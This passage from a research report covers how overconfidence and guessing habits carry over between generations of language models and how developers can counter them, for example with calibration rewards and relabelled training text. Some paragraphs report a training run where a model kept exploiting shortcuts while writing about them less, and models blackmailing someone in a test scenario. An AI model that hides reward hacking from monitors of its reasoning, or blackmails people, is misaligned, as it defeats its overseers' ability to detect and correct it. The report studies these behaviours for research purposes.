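
A developer that replaced only one part could badly underestimate a route. If either old part were enough to sustain the habit, each single replacement might leave the rate near 80%, and the developer would see that the two parts mattered only after replacing both. The remaining 20% in the example could come from the pretrained weights, from right-or-wrong scoring or from another part that nobody replaced.

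Chance can also produce an apparent interaction. Training twice on the same data can give different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are partly random, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out. Suppose the rate varies across identical runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. The 10-point excess combines four rates, so with one run of each version its standard deviation is 8 points, and the excess could easily be noise. Three runs of each version would lower the standard deviation to 4.6 points. Testing five parts in every combination, three times each, would take 96 runs.

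In the closest real example, Google DeepMind researchers swapped teachers, much as Itzhak and colleagues swapped datasets. They trained versions of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different teachers' answers to the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. They then looked for three traits of released Gemini models: doubting that the year is 2026, blackmailing someone in a contrived scenario, and expressing distress when repeatedly told they are wrong.

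The doubts about the date and the blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but largely disappeared when the answers came from Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1 or the models that Olmo's developers had used. Distress, however, fell when the prompts changed, regardless of which model wrote the answers. One model's traits can evidently have different sources, so finding the source of a habit of guessing wouldn't show where a habit of hedging came from.

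The researchers replaced Gemini's answers to only the 734 prompts where an answer from Gemini or from Olmo's data mentioned a date. This removed the confusion about the year, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. Gemini's other answers seem to have been enough to produce the trait after the deletion, which may explain why filtering so often works less well than expected. A developer that relied on deletion would have wrongly ruled out the data that mattered most. That risk is a stronger reason to replace suspect data instead of deleting it than the loss of a training stage. Of the three traits, unjustified doubt about the date is the closest to an epistemic habit, though it concerns one fact rather than how a model handles ignorance in general.

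Results from small models may be wrong for large ones. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, training on correct answers that models had no way of knowing taught them to guess. A small model knows less, so the same data would contain more such answers, and an experiment on it could exaggerate how much the data contributes. A small model may also lack a trait for an unrelated reason. Olmo didn't blackmail anyone, and the Google DeepMind researchers think this was probably because it wasn't capable enough. A developer could repeat the experiment at two or three sizes to see whether the ranking of the routes changes, then check the result with one replacement in a larger model.

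### What laboratories are known to run

Companies have published examples of most of these tests, but rarely for calibration or hedging. OpenAI applied the fixed test to two stages of one model when it compared GPT-4's calibration before and after its later training. In the goblin investigation, OpenAI audited a reward, searched the fine-tuning data and tracked the tic during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Google DeepMind has both compared stages of training and replaced teachers. The Olmo team replaced one generation's preference data with the next's and measured general ability.

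None of these published tests traced a habit of confidence or hedging from one generation to the next. Companies may well do more in private, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* argues that training and evaluation generally don't measure calibration. A company that doesn't measure it would have no record of its older models' calibration, and would have to start by running the fixed test on whatever checkpoints it kept.

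## How a developer could stop a habit from passing on

Once a developer knows which reused part of training carries a habit, it can repair that part, replace it or stop using it. If the developer isn't sure, it may have to do this for several parts at once, because the habit can return through any part left unchanged.

### New ratings and old comparisons

If raters favor bluffing, the simplest remedy is to instruct them to score "I don't know" above a wrong guess, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong answer. Hosking and colleagues' raters did track errors more closely after working through a list of them. But raters in the same study missed most mistakes in authoritative prose, and instructions can't make raters penalize mistakes they don't notice.

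Giving raters the right answer may therefore help more than telling them about hedges. In the EMBER tests, people who had a reference answer judged plain and hedged replies about equally well, while several AI judges with the same reference did not. But somebody has to find the answer first, and many requests have no single right one. For those, developers could at least train raters to choose "unsure" instead of the firmer answer.

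Giving raters new instructions doesn't change the comparisons already collected. In the earlier example, the developer has 80,000 old comparisons, in which the plain answer won 55% of the time, and 20,000 new ones, in which the hedged answer won 60%. If new raters rejudged old pairs and also chose the hedged answer 60% of the time, they would have to rejudge about 13,300 pairs before the two kinds of answer won equally often overall. Counting every new comparison twice would have the same effect without any new ratings, but it would also double the influence of the new raters' other preferences.

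Real datasets need less relabelling than this, because few of their pairs contrast a hedged answer with an unhedged one. To teach a model when to hedge, the developer also has to write new pairs, such as a wrong answer from the current model paired with an admission that it doesn't know.

The evidence for this is indirect, because neither Hosking and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues trained a model on relabelled comparisons to see whether it hedged better. *Know When You're Wrong* also gives reason for doubt, since it found that preference training harmed calibration even though the comparisons always favoured the correct label.

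### Rewards that count stated confidence

Leng and colleagues' PPO-M and PPO-C keep a biased reward model and repair it or correct its scores. Where a program can check the answers, a developer can drop the reward model and reward calibration directly. Damani and colleagues do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

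$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2$$

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about a date. If it states 95% confidence, its reward is 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975 when right and −0.95² = −0.9025 when wrong, for an average of 0.3 × 0.9975 − 0.7 × 0.9025, or about −0.33. If it states 30%, its reward is 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, for an average of 0.09. Under the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, both statements would average 0.3.

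For any chance p of being right, the average reward simplifies to

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term is smallest when the stated confidence is honest. The first term grows with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Squaring the error matters because, with a penalty of |q − Y|, a model that was right 60% of the time would minimize its penalty by claiming 100% confidence.

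RLCR's formula also rewards guessing over abstaining. A guess that has a 30% chance of being right, and is given with 30% confidence, scores 0.09 on average, while an abstention graded as a wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. The model therefore learns to keep guessing and to admit that it is guessing. That helps a reader who sees the confidence number, but AA-Omniscience would still count the wrong guesses as errors.

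Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
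|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The RLCR model also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty, which made its responses longer (249 tokens on HotpotQA, compared with 92). But most of the benefit came from the reward. Without the analysis, the RLCR model used 113 tokens and had a calibration error of 0.09. Prompting the ordinary model to write a similar analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

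For a version trained on mathematics, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 had written the analysis of uncertainty. On unrelated questions, this warm-up lowered calibration error from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, perhaps because the fine-tuning made the model forget things.

Ma and colleagues later argued that RLCR lowers accuracy even on the subject the model is trained on. In their tests with Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 40.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 32.8% after RLCR. On a set of programming problems, the figures were 32.0% and 26.7%. They attribute this to a conflict between raising accuracy and lowering confidence when one reward drives both.

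These are the worst cases, and the gap on the AIME amounts to only about two of its 30 questions. When both models had to state their confidence, the RLCR model was more accurate than the ordinary one on three of the five mathematics tests, though its average over all five was slightly lower, at 56.5% compared with 57.4%. The ordinary model averaged 60.4% when it didn't have to state its confidence. Much of the apparent loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from asking for a confidence number. On code, however, the RLCR model was less accurate in all three tests.

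Ma and colleagues' own method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and the confidence statement separately, and each reward changes only the probabilities of its own tokens. The confidence target blends the result of the current attempt with the share of the model's eight attempts that were right. DCPO averaged 60.8% on the mathematics tests with a calibration error of 0.128, close to RLCR's 0.139. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the calibration error doubled. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports keeping both accuracy and calibration, mainly on mathematics, by changing how training compares the attempts. So the loss of accuracy looks avoidable, at least where a program can mark the answers.

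### Rewriting the confidence in model-written text

A developer that wants to keep an older model's text can change the confidence stated in it. Xi, Zhang and colleagues tested this on factual questions in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (September 2026). They used Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, which reason before answering and state a confidence from 1 to 100. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-14B got under 7% of answers right, and its calibration error was 0.661.

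The researchers trained a probe to predict whether a model's answer would be right by reading its activations just before it answered. They trained the probe on 10,000 trivia questions with known answers. Across four sets of questions and both models, the probe's calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the models' stated confidence. The activations evidently contained information about whether an answer would be right that the stated confidence didn't reflect.

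To put that signal into words, Xi and colleagues had each model answer training questions 20 times and replaced the confidence in each response with the probe's score. For example, Qwen3-14B wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture (it was Glasgow) and gave its confidence as 85%. The researchers changed this to 66%, both in the reasoning and after the answer. A judge model then rejected texts whose tone no longer fitted the number, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained base model on 10,000 of the remaining texts, without using the probe again.

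These are the results for Qwen3-14B, on trivia like that in the training data and on three other sets:

| Confidence in the training text | Calibration error, trivia | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Original stated confidence, kept | 0.159 | 0.522 |
| Share of attempts that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| Probe's score for each response | 0.024 | 0.113 |
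| Probe's average score for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 |

All four students got about 28% of the questions in the other sets right, so they differed in how sure they said they were and hardly at all in what they knew. (The student that kept the original confidence also trained without extra weight on the final number. Without that weight, the error for the probe's scores was 0.129.)

Each student followed the confidence in its training text. On the quarter of trivia responses where the original model's confidence most exceeded the probe's, the student trained on the probe's confidence differed from the probe by 0.16 on average, while the student trained on the original confidence differed by 0.59. This is the most direct evidence so far that model-written text can pass on overconfidence expressed in words. Both students started from the pretrained base, so neither inherited anything through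 the older model's later weights.

The study doesn't fully test inheritance. It doesn't report how confident the base model would have sounded after fine-tuning on text with no confidence in it. The probe was also trained with an answer key, so the model learned good calibration from the probe's scores as well as losing its old confidence.

CaOPD also rewrites the confidence in the target, using the student's success rate on its own attempts. Xi and colleagues found that such success rates estimated a question's difficulty more accurately than the probe did, but training on them produced a worse student. They think a student can learn the probe's ranking of questions because the ranking reflects something in the model's own activations. Some of the variation in success rates isn't reflected in those activations, so a student can only memorize it for each training question.

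The edits also covered the reasoning, which matters because a developer who corrected only the last line of each text could leave the old confidence in the rest. ConfTuner, another method in the comparison, trained only the final number. Among its responses that also gave a confidence while reasoning, 28% had a gap of more than 20 points between the two figures, compared with 0.1% for the probe's student.

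The method needs access to activations, which a developer has for its own models but usually not for another company's. It also doesn't detect firm misconceptions. When Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question regardless of the order of the options, the probe's score still averaged 0.67. On mathematics, the probe could rank answers, but its percentages were inaccurate.

The labels would be out of date if the successor knew more than its predecessor, because they reflect what the older model knew. If the predecessor was 30% sure of a fact that the successor has learned, the text would teach the successor to doubt it. The developer would need to produce the labels again with a model built on the new base model.

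### Why filtering out words may leave the habit in place

Deleting examples that contain "I'm certain" is easier than changing how confident the examples sound, but a model trained on the remaining examples would still sound sure. In the trivia game, people relied on answers with "The answer is" almost as often as on answers with "I'm certain". Deleting every answer without a hedge would remove too much, because many of those answers are justifiably confident.

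Filtering also fails for traits that are easier to recognize. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) discuss possible reasons for the Gemini results, in which replacing the answers to a small set of prompts removed a trait but deleting the prompts didn't. Very mild examples may get through the filter and teach the stronger behavior. Subliminal learning may carry the trait through unrelated text. Or the model may learn from the answers what sort of assistant wrote them, and then behave like that assistant in other ways. If so, training on many brisk answers about cooking could help teach a model to bluff about medicine.

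Penalizing words during reinforcement learning can be worse than filtering them, because the model can keep the behavior and stop mentioning it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) also reached the model's written reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of them in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

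If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the mentions stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention fewer of its shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

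The run had nothing to do with calibration, but a developer could make the same mistake when training how a model expresses confidence. If the developer penalized "I'm guessing" in the model's reasoning, hoping for fewer guesses, the model might guess just as often without saying so. Anyone counting the phrase would wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

### Starting from a clean base or changing the teacher

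Restarting from older weights removes whatever later training added, and in Roe and colleagues' preference training it mostly kept traits from growing. The restart is quick if the developer kept its pretrained base, because pretraining takes most of the time. The developer then has to reteach what the old model learned after pretraining.

If the pretrained base model has the habit, the developer has to repeat the pretraining. Even then, the new base may not be free of it, because its pretraining may include other models' text near the end, as Olmo 3's did. A checkpoint from before that point would have less of the habit but be less skilled.

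Starting from a clean base model also helps little if the old text stays in the training data. Xi and colleagues trained a student from the base model on text with the original confidence, and it was still almost as overconfident as the old model. When they put the probe's scores in the text and started from the finished model, calibration error on the other sets was 0.135, compared with 0.113 when they started from the base. In this experiment, the text mattered far more than the starting weights. Starting from the base did also raise accuracy on those sets, from 25.8% to 27.9%.

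Switching to a teacher from another model family removes the old teacher's style and most subliminal transfer. This worked for Gemini's doubts about the date and for blackmail, but not for distress. However, the new teacher has its own habits, and the developer knows less about where they came from. The new teacher also knows different facts, so its answers may teach the student to guess in cases where the old teacher's answers would not have. If the new teacher is another company's closed model, the developer may get only its text, without the full probabilities behind it. Busbridge and colleagues found that students stayed better calibrated when they learned from a teacher's full probabilities.

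The developer also loses the old teacher's good habits. Engels and Nanda draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same experiments, that a desirable behavior is easier to pass on once a teacher has learned it, perhaps through reinforcement learning. A developer could calibrate one model well and then have it write training data for its successors.

### Making wrong guesses costly

If right-or-wrong scoring teaches each generation to guess, a developer can counter this by deducting points for wrong answers. In the earlier GRPO example, a model abstained on five of eight attempts and got one of its three guesses right. With no deduction, training favored guessing. If a wrong answer loses one point, the average score is −0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.60. The right guess then gets an advantage of +1.88, each wrong guess −1.46 and each abstention +0.21. The guesses total −1.04 and the abstentions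 +1.04, so the model learns to abstain more.

The deduction for wrong answers has no effect on a model that never abstains. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so when every attempt is either right or wrong, scores of 1 and −1 give exactly the same result as 1 and 0. The developer has to get the model to abstain sometimes, for example by fine-tuning, before the new scoring can reward abstaining. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* reported a similar obstacle with models that always state the same confidence.

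The cost is that the model withholds some right answers, as Gemini 4 Argon seems to have done.

Artificial Analysis penalizes wrong guesses in AA-Omniscience and in its overall index, but nearly all the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed rewarded guessing. OpenAI researchers argued for penalties, but companies rarely publish the scores they train on, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI uses penalties in its own training.

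In June 2026, OpenAI published a broader attempt to reward good conduct. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues mixed a small amount of data into an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run. The data consisted of realistic conversations that tested traits such as concern for human welfare, openness to correction, and honesty about uncertainty (under the names "truthfulness" and "epistemic humility"). Some scenarios tested whether the model would admit uncertainty or overstate a scientific conclusion.

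The new model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a model with the same starting point and amount of training. The benchmarks covered deception, honesty and health, and the new model made fewer high-confidence medical errors. Training on health conversations alone also improved behavior in other fields, so a developer might not need examples from every subject to teach a model humility.

Jagadeesh and colleagues report no calibration error or abstention rate in their announcement. Higher scores for these traits don't necessarily mean that a model guesses less. The researchers found that OpenAI's models improved substantially on the traits from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.5 Thinking, but GPT-5.5's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was no lower than GPT-5's.

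The trained model also deteriorated less than a comparison model after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, especially outside medicine. The comparison model had been through no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might explain some of the difference. If the training did make the model more resistant, habits of honesty could survive a later stage of training that would otherwise weaken them, as long as the successor starts from the same weights.

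### Overcorrection, and successors already in training

A model that hedges everything is no better calibrated than one that hedges nothing, and it can be less useful. People in the trivia game rarely relied on hedged answers, so a needless hedge can lead them to ignore a correct one. Rewarding every hedge would encourage needless ones. RLCR's squared error is safer because it penalizes underconfidence as well as overconfidence. Stating 60% when the true chance is 90% raises the expected penalty by 0.09, the same as stating 90% when it is 60%.

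Other penalties for overconfidence can backfire. Suppose a developer replaced the squared error with the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, a standard way to score forecasts. If the model had a 30% chance of being right and said so, it would score −0.31 on average. It could score 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it. Answering wrongly on purpose would score higher whenever the model's chance of being right was below about 65%. Damani and colleagues show that their guarantee holds only for scoring rules with a limit on the penalty, and the logarithmic rule has none. A developer should therefore check how often a model hedges or abstains on questions it can answer, as well as on those it can't.

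Even a good remedy can fail if it comes too late, as happened when OpenAI found the source of the goblins only after GPT-5.5 had started training. A developer might notice a change in hedging even later.

With saved checkpoints, a developer that finds a fault in its preference data while the successor is in reinforcement learning can go back to the fine-tuned version and repeat only the later stages. A fault in the pretraining text takes far more work to undo. Recording which model wrote each piece of training text, and under what instructions, also helps, because the current model may be writing examples for the next two generations while the developer is still investigating the fault.
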